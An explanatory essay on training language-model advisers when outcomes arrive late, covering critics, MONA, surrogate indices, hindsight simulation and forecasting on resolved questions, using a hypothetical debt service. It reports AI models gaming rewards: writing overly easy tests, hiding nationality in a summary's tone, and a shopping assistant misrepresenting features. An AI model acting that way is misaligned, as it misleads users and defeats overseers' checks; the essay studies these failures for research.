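A critic is a separate neural network that estimates the value function. PPO, the algorithm that early RLHF systems used, trains a critic alongside the language model. GRPO compares answers within a group instead of training a critic.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model with GRPO, and gives two reasons for leaving out the critic. A critic is usually about as large as the model it assists, so it needs a lot of memory and computation. It also has to predict the final result from a partial answer, which the paper calls inherently difficult when the only reward comes at the end. Many other developers dropped critics after DeepSeek's success.

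In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) measured how accurate a critic was. They took partial solutions to mathematics problems, had the model finish each one 256 times, and used the share of correct answers as the true value. Even late in training, only about 65% of the critic's estimates were within 0.05 of the true value. They also tested whether the critic rated the best of five possible next steps highest, and for most of training it did little better than chance. Replacing the critic with repeated continuations, as VinePPO does, gave higher accuracy on the test problems.

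The critic had looked well trained by the usual measure, explained variance, which was between 0.7 and 0.9, meaning that it predicted 70–90% of the variation in its target. But a critic can score well by predicting which problems are hard, without identifying which step to take next. Similarly, a value function for the debt service could predict arrears quite well from people's incomes and still be useless for choosing between two plans.

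Explained variance can be even more misleading with bootstrapping. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) trained a small model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so any failure pointed to a fault in the method. When the critic's training target included its own earlier estimates, explained variance quickly approached 1 because the critic was mostly predicting itself, while the model's training remained unstable. Training the critic on final outcomes alone made the model's training more stable. The debt service should therefore test its value function against actual arrears at month twelve, among people whose outcomes were not in the training data.

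Several groups have since made critics work better. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) attributed PPO's failures on long reasoning problems to a badly initialised critic and a reward signal that faded over long answers. Training the critic before the main run, and giving the critic and the model separate values of λ, improved results significantly. Qi and colleagues also confined the critic's estimates to the range of possible rewards and stopped rescaling the credits in each batch. On about 40,000 mathematics problems, their method, which sampled one answer per question, did better than a group-based method that sampled 16. This matters for the debt service, which can't form groups.

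Making a critic larger may not make it more accurate. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary critics with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters to estimate the same value function, and found similar errors at every size. A critic that reasoned in words before giving a score improved more reliably with size. Even GPT-5 estimated a model's chances poorly when it had too little information about that model. A value function describes the prospects under one particular policy, so estimates based on the old debt adviser may be wrong for people who continue with a new one.

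*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison, with more than 1,200 training runs on simulated control problems, mathematics, and tasks done by typing computer commands. Critics generally helped most when each update used few episodes. On the command-line tasks, PPO led GRPO by up to 5.9 percentage points with 128 or 512 episodes per update, but the two were level with 2,048. At the small end of that range, PPO matched GRPO's accuracy with about a quarter of the computing time. These tasks had only one training run per setting, so the exact margins are uncertain.

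Wei and colleagues explain the pattern by how closely an update points in the direction that would really increase the reward. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the expected similarity is approximately

c ÷ √(1 + ν ÷ B)

where B is the number of episodes, ν measures the noise, and c is the similarity that remains when the noise has averaged out. Bootstrapping usually lowers ν, but errors in the critic also lower c. Suppose the debt service's estimates have a c of 0.8 and a ν of 1,000, while real outcomes have a c of 1 and a ν of 10,000. With 1,000 people, the estimates give the better direction, by 0.57 to 0.30. With 100,000 people, the outcomes do, by 0.95 to 0.80. The two are equal at 15,000 people.

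Wei and colleagues tested the formula only on the control problems, where it closely matched measurements. In mathematics, GRPO overtook the version of PPO that relied most on its critic's estimates, but only caught up with versions that gave the final outcome more weight.

None of these experiments tested whether a critic can replace an outcome that is still months away, which is how the debt service would like to use one. The true result was available as soon as an attempt ended, and in the most successful methods the critic learned from it directly. Critics reduced the computation needed to learn from outcomes that had already arrived. A critic used in place of an outcome six months away is closer to what economists call a surrogate index, a prediction of a long-term outcome from several short-term measurements.

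### Sutskever's argument

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company SSI, said in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*) that he expects value functions to return. In the usual form of reinforcement learning, a model may take hundreds of thousands of steps before anyone grades its solution, and it learns nothing until then. A value function could provide a signal sooner, much as losing a piece tells a chess player at once that something went wrong. If a model spends a thousand steps on an approach and concludes that it is unpromising, it could immediately learn to avoid that approach in similar situations.

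Patel raised DeepSeek's objection that it may be too hard to predict the result from the middle of an attempt because, in programming for instance, a wrong idea is often followed by a correction. Sutskever replied that this showed a "lack of faith in deep learning", and that deep learning could do it, though it might be difficult. The later work on critics partly supports him. He also said that anything a value function makes possible can be done without one, "just more slowly".

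For a mathematics problem, "more slowly" means more computing time, but for the debt service it means more years, so a good value function would be far more useful there. It would also be harder to obtain. Chess players know how much losing a piece hurts their chances because they and others have finished a great many games. A model can often find out by reasoning that a proof is failing, because the proof contains everything relevant. Whether a repayment plan will last through the winter depends on facts that aren't in the conversation, and the service has to observe some complete years before it can estimate them.

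### Using a human forecast as the value estimate

The estimate can also come from a person. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed this at Google DeepMind as a safety measure. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". After each action, an overseer estimates how useful it will be for the rest of the task, and the system receives

reward = immediate reward + overseer's approval

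Rewards from later steps don't count towards the action. The system can still learn to act with foresight, but only where the overseer can see why an action would help.

MONA is designed to prevent a system from using one step to make a later reward easier to get. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and was rewarded if the program passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model wrote tests that were correct but far too easy, and then wrote bad programs. With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the programs did better on separate, thorough tests.

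In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected each applicant from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Under MONA, it didn't learn to do this, and it reached roughly the best score possible without that information.

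The protection works only if approval doesn't depend on outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary, the hidden signals came back. They warn that a prediction market could fail the same way, because traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward. A value function trained on outcomes would also have this weakness, since it would learn that a summary's tone predicts the reward.

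For the debt service, an experienced counsellor could score each conversation on the day it took place, without waiting even six months. A counsellor who read the loan's terms would see that the payments rise after month six and would probably give the loan a low score. The forecast wouldn't have to be accurate. If the counsellor put the chance of staying out of arrears at 50% with the loan and 75% with the repayment plan, both figures would be wrong, but training would still correctly favour the repayment plan.

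However, the forecast is a substitute for the outcome, so the adviser can get a higher reward by persuading the counsellor than by helping the borrower. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA doesn't remove this incentive or prevent flattery within a single reply. A counsellor who checks the figures independently is harder to mislead than a borrower, but still has to forecast the outcome.

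MONA also gives up strategies that work for reasons people don't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an AlphaGo move that looked like a blunder to expert players but turned out to be brilliant. They think the method is probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025, and intend it for much more capable ones whose plans people could no longer check. In debt advice, the loss might be less dramatic but still important. If a lenient plan kept 2 more people in 100 out of arrears than a strict one, counsellors might never have noticed, and an adviser trained on their forecasts would not learn to prefer the lenient plan.

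## Predicting the late outcome from early measurements

Economists and medical statisticians often forecast late outcomes from early measurements, such as whether a tumour has shrunk or a trainee has found work. They use a surrogate index to try to estimate the long-term effect of a new policy before its long-term outcomes arrive. This is harder than estimating a value function for a familiar policy.

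### How the index works

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines a new experiment with an older dataset. The older dataset contains early measurements and late outcomes, but needn't record who received the treatment. The experiment records who received the treatment and everyone's early measurements, but its late outcomes haven't happened yet. The analyst uses the older data to fit a formula that predicts the late outcome from the early measurements, then applies it to everyone in the experiment. The estimated effect is the difference between the average predictions for the treatment and control groups.

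Suppose the debt service uses a single early measurement, whether a person pays on time in month one. In its old data, two thirds of people did. Of these, 20% were in arrears at month twelve, compared with 50% of the others, which gives the usual 30% overall. If a new version of the adviser raises on-time payment by 10 percentage points, the predicted change in arrears is

0.10 × (0.20 − 0.50) = −0.03

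or a fall of 3 points. By the sample-size rule, the service needs about 360 people per arm to detect the change in payments, and has the result after a month. To detect a 3-point change in arrears directly, it would need about 3,700 people per arm and twelve months. With 8,300 volunteers joining each month, it could recruit either number within a month, so most of the saving is in waiting time.

The index also needs fewer people, which matters for smaller effects. Detecting a 0.2-point change in arrears directly would take almost 17 years of recruiting volunteers, while detecting it through the index would take about 19 months, or 80,000 people per arm. The sample is smaller because the index leaves out the variance in arrears that on-time payment doesn't explain, which is about nine-tenths of the total.

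This precision can be misleading. Sigerson and colleagues warn that the confidence intervals from a surrogate index allow for chance but not for hidden confounding, and that they are especially narrow when the early measurements explain little of the outcome. If the 20% and 50% don't describe what happens under the new version, recruiting more people will narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

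### The three assumptions

Let W be the version a person received, S their early measurements, Y their late outcome and X the information the service had about them at the start. The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and the bar | means "among people with the same". Athey and colleagues prove that the index gives the right average effect under three assumptions.

Unconfoundedness requires that, in the new experiment,

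W ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)) | X

where Y(1) and S(1) are the results a person would have with the new version, and Y(0) and S(0) those with the old one. In words, nothing that affects a person's results also influenced which version they got, apart from what X records. Random assignment guarantees this.

Surrogacy requires that, in the new experiment,

W ⊥ Y | S, X

Given someone's early measurements and starting position, knowing which version they used must not improve the prediction of arrears. The whole effect of the advice therefore has to pass through the early measurements, which is called full mediation. Bibaut and colleagues point out that full mediation isn't enough, because a hidden cause of both the early and late outcomes can still violate the first requirement.

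Comparability requires that

P ⊥ Y | S, X

where P records whether a person belongs to the old data or the new experiment. People with the same early measurements and starting position must have the same chance of arrears in both. The old data must also include people like everyone in the experiment, since otherwise there is nothing to base their predictions on.

Surrogacy is especially doubtful for a product that people keep using. Sigerson and colleagues note that a permanent change keeps affecting people after the early measurements, which violates the classical assumption. If the debt service's new version also gives better advice in month six, an index based on month one will miss that benefit.

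The service also can't check the assumptions when it most needs to, before the late outcomes arrive. Athey and colleagues show that the two sets of data can't be used to test the three assumptions together, except by checking whether both sets cover the same kinds of people. To test surrogacy, the service needs to know which version each person got and the late outcome for that same person, so it has to wait for at least some outcomes.

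### Payments made with borrowed money

Suppose the new version gets its extra 10 people in 100 to pay on time by recommending a new loan. Under the old version, these people would have missed the month-one payment, and half of them would have ended up in arrears. With the new loan to repay, 60% of them end up in arrears. The index still predicts that the overall share of people in arrears will fall from 30% to 27%, but it rises to 31%.

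The surrogacy assumption fails because the loan affects arrears in a way that on-time payment doesn't reflect. Among people who paid on time in month one, 20% end up in arrears under the old version and about 25% under the new one. Comparability also fails, because nobody in the old data had such a loan. As with the value function, adding some loan customers to the old data wouldn't be enough. If half the people in it had used the new version, comparability would hold, but the index would still predict a fall of 2.7 points.

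The service could record new borrowing as another early measurement. With data on enough past borrowers, the fitted formula would show that a payment made with a loan is a bad sign. Athey and colleagues recommend several measurements for this reason, and give a similar example from advertising. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked on them were probably more likely to buy. A misleading advertisement can attract clicks without making anyone want the product, so an index based on clicks alone would overrate it. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website to the index would probably reduce the error.

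Extra measurements help only if they capture the ways a new policy affects the outcome. The service would have to think to measure new borrowing before the adviser started recommending it, and then to measure payments made by selling a car or skipping the rent.

### A job-training programme with nine years of data

Athey and colleagues tested the method on Greater Avenues for Independence, a Californian programme that helped welfare recipients find work. In the late 1980s, researchers randomly assigned people to the programme or to a control group, and later obtained 36 quarters of employment records. In Riverside, where 4,405 people were in the programme and 1,040 in the control group, the programme raised average employment over those nine years by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2.

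The test treated Riverside as a new experiment whose late outcomes were still unknown. The old data came from 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, without any record of who had been in the programme. The early measurements were employment, earnings and welfare payments in each quarter so far. The table compares the resulting index with a simpler method, which uses the average effect on employment to date as its estimate of the long-term effect.

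| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

After six quarters, the index gave an estimate close to the true effect of 6.4 points, seven and a half years before the full result was available. The simple method gave almost twice the true effect, because the programme's benefit was large at first and then faded. For earnings, the index's estimate of $239 a quarter was also close to the true effect of $249.

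However, the simple method did get the direction right, which may be enough for choosing between two versions. The experts Sigerson and colleagues consulted found it hard to improve on the short-run effect on the outcome itself, but most judged methods by whether they led to the same decision, not by how accurate the estimate was.

With all 36 quarters available, Athey and colleagues could also test the assumptions. Surrogacy clearly failed after one quarter, as people in the programme went on to have employment 5.2 points higher than control participants with the same early record. After six quarters the difference was only 0.4 points, well within the range of chance. Comparability did worse at six quarters, with people in Riverside having long-run employment 1.1 points lower than people elsewhere with the same early record, a difference of three standard errors. The index may still have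 worked because a gap that is the same for everyone affects both arms equally and cancels out.

Athey and colleagues also calculated the range of possible effects without each assumption. With six quarters of measurements but no surrogacy assumption, the effect could lie anywhere from −18.6 to +12.4 points. Without the comparability assumption, the range was −7.6 to +19.4. So the early data alone couldn't show whether the programme helped or harmed, and the precise estimate of 6.1 depended on the assumptions.

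An analyst in 1990 wouldn't have known that six quarters were enough and three were not. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a public library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies, so that later evaluations of similar programmes can rely on them. The library should suit job training, where programmes resemble one another, but it would help less with an AI adviser whose training pushes it towards new kinds of advice.

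### Choosing discounts by predicted revenue

The job-training test used the index only to estimate an effect. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) used one to learn a policy, which is closer to what the debt service needs. The researchers worked with *The Boston Globe*, which wanted to know which digital subscribers to offer a discount. A discount loses money on subscribers who would have stayed anyway, and the gain from those it persuades to stay takes years to arrive.

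In August 2018 the newspaper offered 806 of about 45,000 sampled subscribers a rate of $4.99 a week instead of $6.93 for eight weeks. It chose them at random, with higher probabilities for those who seemed likely to cancel. The index used six months of payments and reading to predict later revenue. A learning algorithm then looked for the rule for assigning discounts that would maximize predicted revenue.

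After 18 months, Yang and colleagues compared this rule with one learned from actual 18-month revenue. The rule based on the index earned an estimated $8 less per subscriber, with a 95% confidence interval from $24 less to $5 more. It did better than offering no discounts, but rules that maximised revenue over the first one to six months were not detectably better than offering none.

The comparison had limited power because few people had received the discount and the estimate depended on revenue from the 28% of subscribers for whom the two rules disagreed. The interval includes zero, but also a loss that the newspaper might care about. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed a real difference, and that similar businesses might get worse results, especially with other kinds of offer. They also report that the method was worth $4–5 million over three years across two experiments,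 but they calculated this from predicted revenue, so it doesn't independently confirm the predictions.

Discounts chosen using an index based on only one month of data did no better than offering no discounts. Subscribers were still paying the reduced price at that point, so none had reacted to the later price increase. The debt service would have the same problem if it measured payments while a creditor's payment freeze was still in force.

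Learning a policy can take a less accurate index than estimating an effect. Yang and colleagues show that the learned policy is still the best one if the index correctly predicts which option is better in each comparison for every type of person, even if it gets the size of the difference wrong. If a lenient plan reduces a person's risk of arrears by 2 points and the index predicts a reduction of 6, the service still picks the right plan. The index in the loan example fails even this weaker condition, because it gets the direction wrong.

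An index, like a critic, may predict outcomes accurately and still be a poor guide for choosing actions. The newspaper's policy also had only two options, to offer a discount or not. A language model can write any reply, so it has many more ways to raise the prediction without improving the outcome.

### Updating the prediction every day

A surrogate index usually makes its prediction at a fixed time, whereas Spotify revises its predictions as each day's data arrive. Its recommender is meant to find podcasts that people will return to over two months, but a newly released show has no two-month record. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that starts learning about a show from its first days.

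For each show, the algorithm keeps a probability distribution over the average listening on each of the 60 days after a recommendation. The initial distribution comes from older shows with complete records. Each new day of data updates the distribution for that day and, through correlations in past data, for the days still to come. To make a recommendation, the algorithm draws a random set of values from each show's distribution and picks the show with the highest 60-day total, a method called Thompson sampling. Shows with uncertain prospects sometimes get a high draw, so the algorithm keeps trying them until it has more data.

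Suppose that a typical show gets 10 days of listening per person over the two months, that the standard deviation between shows is 4 days, and that the correlation between a show's first-week average and its two-month average is 0.8. A new show has a first week one standard deviation above the mean, measured over very many listeners. The expected two-month figure rises to

10 + 0.8 × 4 = 13.2 days

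and the standard deviation of the belief falls to

4 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 2.4 days

The remaining 2.4 days of uncertainty comes from what listeners will do later, so the algorithm can't reduce it by including more listeners in the first week and has to wait.

Zhang and colleagues define the value of progressive feedback as how much information the incomplete records add about a show's true average reward, beyond what the complete records provide. In the example, this is about 0.74 bits before anyone has completed the 60 days. They prove an upper limit on regret that falls as this value rises. If early listening predicts later listening well, the expected regret can be low for each day's users even before the first two-month result is complete. If early listening has no predictive value, the limit is the usual one for Thompson sampling with delayed rewards.

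Spotify then ran a live test in a recommendation system that serves hundreds of millions of users. The version with progressive feedback did significantly better than one without, and Spotify has since made it a core part of its recommender. This is stronger evidence than the newspaper's comparison, because the predictions influenced real recommendations in a randomised test. But Spotify was choosing among shows that other people had made, and the theory assumes that new shows come from the same population as old ones. That assumption may not hold when training a language model, which is more like producing new shows to do well in their first week.

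The debt service could treat each version of the adviser as a show and monthly payments as the early data. Its main difficulty would be forming the starting belief. Spotify can learn how early and late results are related from many older shows, whereas the service completes only two rounds of feedback in three years. The service has plenty of data on individuals, and people who pay early tend to stay out of arrears, but this doesn't show that a version with more early payers will have lower arrears.

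### Correcting for hidden common causes

A hidden common cause can produce that gap between people and versions. Suppose 60% of volunteers have a steady income, which the service doesn't record. Eight in nine of them pay on time in month one, and 10% end up in arrears. Of the other volunteers, a third pay on time and 60% end up in arrears. Within each group, people who pay on time are as likely to end up in arrears as those who don't. The old data would still look the same as before, with arrears of 20% among people who paid on time and 50% among the others. If payment reminders get another 10 people in 100 to pay on time, all of them without a steady income, the index predicts a 3-point fall in arrears, but the reminders have no effect on arrears.

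Recording income would solve the problem, but the service may have only a rough indicator of it. Suppose the service knows whether people had been in the same job for a year when they signed up, which is true of 80% of those with a steady income and 30% of the others. Adding this to the index as an ordinary measurement only reduces the predicted fall from 3 points to about 2.4, because job history doesn't capture much of the difference in income.

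*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) shows how two imperfect indicators of the hidden cause can remove the error. The first, such as the job history, must be available in both sets of data and unaffected by the treatment or the early measurements. The second is needed only in the old data, and it must add no information about the late outcome once the hidden cause and the early measurements are known. For the debt service, the second indicator might be an answer to a later survey about job security.

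One version of their method replaces the ordinary prediction with a score that corrects for the noise in the indicator. In the example, the right score is −0.1 for people who had been in the same job for a year and 0.9 for everyone else. These aren't possible probabilities, but they have the right averages:

steady income: 0.8 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.10

no steady income: 0.3 × (−0.1) + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.60

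The service can find the scores without seeing anyone's income. It groups people in the old data by their month-one payment and survey answer, then looks for scores whose average matches the arrears rate in every group. The groups contain different shares of people with steady incomes, so only the right scores match the rate in all of them. Reminders don't change anyone's job history, so the average score is the same in both arms of the experiment and the predicted effect is correctly zero.

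Hung and Chen report that their estimates closely matched experimental results for Job Corps, an American training programme, in cases where the standard index was biased. But the method depends on finding indicators that meet its conditions. It also assumes that the treatment affects the late outcome only through the early measurements, so it can't correct for the new loan. The old data don't show who received the treatment, and the experiment doesn't yet have the late outcome, so no calculation can recover an effect that bypasses the measurements.

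The service could instead learn the index from past experiments by comparing each one's effect on early payments with its effect on arrears a year later. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) takes this approach for cases where a hidden cause affects both the early and the late outcomes. Sigerson and colleagues report that their experts broadly agree it is better, where possible, to learn the index from experiments than from ordinary records.

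But small experiments can bring the confounding back. Suppose the service spends a year's volunteers on 50 experiments with 1,000 people per arm. Chance will put slightly more people with steady incomes in one arm than in the other, and that arm will have more on-time payments and lower arrears. If the real effects on payment have a standard deviation of 1 point between experiments, and payment still has no effect on arrears, fitting a line through the results will give a false reduction in arrears of about 0.25 points for each extra point of on-time payment. The old data gave 0.3, so the experiments would have removed little of the error. With 20,000 people per arm, the false effect would fall to about 0.05, but a year's volunteers would only be enough for two experiments.

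Sigerson and colleagues describe a way to separate the shared chance errors. The analyst randomly splits the people in each experiment into two halves, then measures the effect on payments in one half and the effect on arrears in the other. A chance surplus of people with steady incomes in one half then doesn't affect the measurement in the other, so the false relation disappears on average. Noise in the payment estimates would still make a real relation look too weak. With 500 people per arm in each half, it would appear at about a tenth of its true size. Researchers at Netflix have developed estimators that measure and adjust for this kind of error. Meta has used its experiments to build a model that predicts the long-term results of new ones.

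These methods need many completed experiments. An index learned only from experiments needs at least as many of them as it has early measurements, and most organisations have too few that ran for long enough. The new experiment must also work in a similar way to the old ones. One expert gave the example of a service that finds a link between engagement at seven days and at sixty days, then sends its users a notification every seven days. Engagement on day seven will rise, but the old link is no reason to expect more people to still be using the service on day sixty.

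## Training on simulated outcomes and on outcomes already known

A surrogate index shortens the wait, but people still have to use a new version long enough to produce early measurements. A developer can avoid this wait by simulating what happens after the AI's advice, or by training on past events whose outcomes are already known. Both methods supply outcomes as fast as computers can process them. But simulated outcomes are only as accurate as the simulator, and past events show only what followed the decisions people actually made.

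### Rating advice after a simulated result

The shopping assistant that learned to overstate what televisions could do came from a comparison of two training methods. Liang and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. In this method, the user talks to the assistant and makes a decision, a language model simulates the result, and the user rates the service only after that.

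They tried this in three settings: shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing an online course. In each, the user picked one of three options or none. The assistant had a list of eight features for each option, with each entry favourable, unfavourable or missing. Two small open models from Meta, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, served as the assistant. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B played the user, simulated the results and supplied 10,000 training comparisons per setting.

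The researchers measured the user's real benefit separately from the ratings. Choosing nothing scored 0 and an unsuitable item scored −1. A suitable item scored

lowest price of any suitable item ÷ price paid

so someone who paid $1,860 for a television when a suitable one cost $1,438 scored 0.77. When Llama-2-7B trained on immediate shopping ratings, its average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average benefit was −0.71. With simulated results, the rating was only 0.41 and the benefit was 0.18. Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern with restaurants and courses.

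Among the 200 human buyers, the regret rate, measured by whether buyers chose to return the item, was 64% after training on immediate ratings and 23% after training with simulated results. The simulated user also behaved much like real ones. In each of ten shopping scenarios, a majority of the 30 people who judged it preferred the store that the language model chose.

### Why an inaccurate simulator can still help

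Liang and colleagues argue that a simulator doesn't have to be accurate to remove the incentive to mislead. A simulator's probabilities don't change with the adviser's claims, unlike the beliefs of a person who rates the advice on the spot. Suppose a repayment plan keeps 60 people in 100 out of arrears, and the adviser implies that it keeps 90 out. The simulator's estimate might be 55 or 65, but the adviser's exaggeration doesn't raise it, so training doesn't reward the exaggeration.

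In one experiment, the researchers replaced the large simulator with the assistant's own small model. The small model simulated results less accurately, but the average benefit was still 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the large simulator and −0.71 for immediate ratings. Shopping is easy to simulate, however, because whether a television suits the buyer depends on a fact in its specifications. It is harder to simulate whether a repayment plan will last through the winter, because no list of specifications contains the answer.

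A simulator that the adviser's words can't influence may still reward bad recommendations. Suppose it predicts that 75% of people will stay out of arrears with the new loan, when the true figure is 60%, and correctly predicts 70% for the ordinary repayment plan. An adviser that describes both options honestly will still earn more by recommending the loan. What matters is whether the simulator's errors differ between options:

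simulated difference = true difference + error for option A − error for option B

A simulator's errors matter most when they change the difference between the plans being compared. If a lenient plan keeps 72% of people out of arrears and a strict plan 70%, a simulator that puts both figures 10 points too high still ranks the lenient plan first, but one that is right about the strict plan and 3 points too low on the lenient one ranks the strict plan first. Running more simulations doesn't correct this kind of error. The debt service could simulate the 1.7 million people it needs to detect a 0.2-point difference without waiting 17 years, but if the simulator's estimate of the difference is off by a full point, the larger sample will only make the wrong estimate more precise. The simulator would need evidence from real outcomes to estimate such small differences correctly.

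### When the adviser can influence the simulator

The argument requires the simulator's beliefs about the world to be independent of what the adviser wrote. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. If the debt service gave its simulator the full transcript, phrases such as "this is easily affordable" could raise the predicted chance of success, and training would reward the adviser for using them. A summary written by the adviser would have the same problem. The service could instead give the simulator only the terms of the plan and financial data from the person's bank.

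But in debt advice the conversation affects the result. A shopper's decision is over once they have chosen an item, so the simulator needs to know only the choice. Someone on a repayment plan has to keep to it for a year, which may depend on whether the adviser explained it well or made them feel able to ask for help. The simulator can reward good explanations only if it is given the conversation, but then it may also respond to wording that would have no effect on a real borrower. Liang and colleagues' theory allows the conversation to influence what the person does next, so their argument addresses this problem for the simulation of the world but not for the simulation of the person.

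Independence can also fail if training updates the adviser and the simulator together, because training may then raise the reward by altering the simulator. The users in these experiments still remembered the conversation when they gave their rating, so a pleasant manner could raise the rating even after a disappointing result. The debt service can avoid this problem by computing the reward directly from simulated arrears.

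A simulated result may also leave out what the person missed. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a shopper wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant recommended a $950 model and said no other model had them, although a $770 model did. A shopper who learned only that the dishwasher had the right racks would be satisfied. The researchers' other version of the method reveals full information about the options, so it would show the shopper the cheaper model. In debt advice, that version would also need to simulate the plans the adviser didn't mention.

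Simulation has one advantage over a real check, because it can continue past month twelve without any extra waiting. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after N simulated steps changes the difference in value between two policies by at most

γ^(N + 1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) ÷ (1 − γ)

Suppose each step is a month, the reward is 1 for a month out of arrears and 0 for any other month, and γ is 0.95. An endless run of months out of arrears is worth 20. Stopping the simulation after 12 months can cause an error of up to 10.3, and stopping it after 60 months an error of up to 0.9. A five-year simulation could therefore penalise a plan that uses up someone's savings and fails in month 14. But the bound assumes the simulation is correct, and its errors probably grow as it runs further ahead.

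### Forecasting questions whose answers have arrived

A model that only makes forecasts can learn from real outcomes without waiting. A developer can take a question asked in March and answered by May, give the model only information available in March, and score its forecast immediately.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, did this with 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. For each question they chose a random date before it closed, and gave a model with 14 billion parameters news headlines from before that date. The reward was the negative of the Brier score, which is

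(p − y)²

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and the best average score comes from reporting the true probability. If 30% of people fall into arrears, a forecast of 30% for everyone scores 0.21, while a forecast of 10% scores 0.25. Using on-time payment in month one, as the simple surrogate index did, would reduce the score from 0.21 to 0.19. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

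The standard version of GRPO made the model overconfident, with 39% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%. It divides each answer's credit by the spread of rewards in its group, which hides how serious a mistake was. Suppose an event has a 90% chance, and the model produces one forecast of 90% and one of 100%. When the event happens, the 100% forecast scores better by 0.01. When it doesn't, the 100% forecast scores worse by 0.19. The 90% forecast scores better on average, because 0.1 × 0.19 is more than 0.9 × 0.01. After the division, both differences count equally, so training favours the 100% forecast, which scores better nine times in ten. Without the division, only 8% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%.

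The best model also trained on 100,000 automatically generated questions and combined seven forecasts for each test question. A version trained only on the 10,000 real questions scored 0.199, about the same as OpenAI's o1, a leading reasoning model at the time.

*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used a larger model, with 32 billion parameters, but only 5,120 training questions, which a language model generated from news articles. Another language model looked up the answers in later news without seeing the forecasts, so its mistakes added noise but the forecaster could not exploit them. The tests used 500 more generated questions and 293 written by people for the forecasting site Metaculus.

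The table compares the forecasters on each set of test questions. Calibration error is the average gap between forecast probabilities and how often the events happened. It is zero if events with a 70% forecast happen 70% of the time, and the same is true for every other forecast probability.

| Test questions | Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,265 from Polymarket | 14-billion model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
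| | After training, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| | OpenAI o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| | Market price | 0.151 | 0.043 |
| 293 from Metaculus | 32-billion model before training | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| | After training | 0.179 | 0.104 |
| | Untrained 235-billion model | 0.211 | 0.191 |
| 500 generated | 32-billion model before training | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| | After training | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| | Untrained 235-billion model | 0.226 | 0.170 |

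Training on outcomes clearly improved both models, and the trained 32-billion-parameter model did better than a model seven times its size. But before training, the 32-billion-parameter model scored about the same as answering 50% to every question would, and much of its improvement was probably better calibration. On the Polymarket questions, no model was close to as accurate as the market price.

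Most methods of this kind score forecasts from a single date. *AlphaBet* (2026) instead uses each event's outcome to score an agent's decisions at several stages, as more information arrives. The debt service could do the same by scoring forecasts from months one, three and six against the twelve-month check, although the three forecasts about each person would depend on the same outcome.

### Keeping the answers out of the question

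Training on past events goes wrong if the model has access to the outcome. The outcome may appear in the pretraining text, in a news article with the wrong date, or in a page that somebody edited later. Even a small leak can look like skill. Suppose the debt service trains a forecaster on old files, and the files of a third of the people who fell into arrears contain a note about missed payments that staff added afterwards. The forecaster could identify these people with certainty and give everyone else a 22% chance of arrears. Its Brier score would fall from 0.21 to 0.16, an improvement of 26%, but it would be no better at forecasting for new users, whose files don't yet contain the note.

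The choice of questions can also give the answer away. A question such as "Will the company be sold before the end of next year?" can be settled early only by a yes, so a collection of answered questions will contain too many yeses. In their test set, the 2025 team kept only questions whose deadlines had passed when they collected the data. They also used another language model to find and remove questions whose news stories contained later information. Every test forecast dated from after the last training question had ended. The model saw each training question only once, in order of date, because repeated passes taught it the answers to those particular questions.

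*Future-as-Label* trained only on events that ended after the original model's knowledge cutoff, and left out articles without a clear date. But its training and test questions were less clearly separated. The training forecasts ran to 30 January 2025 and looked up to several weeks ahead, while the test forecasts began on 1 February, so some training answers probably came from the test period.

Leaks are harder to prevent when the model does its own research. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let a model search the web while it trained on more than 2,100 old Polymarket questions, with several layers of filters to remove anything published after each question's cutoff. Calibration improved by 30–40%, and searches per attempt fell from 3.8 to 2.25. The result depends on the filters, because a model that searches for evidence may also learn to find whatever they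 miss.

### Filling in rewards when events end

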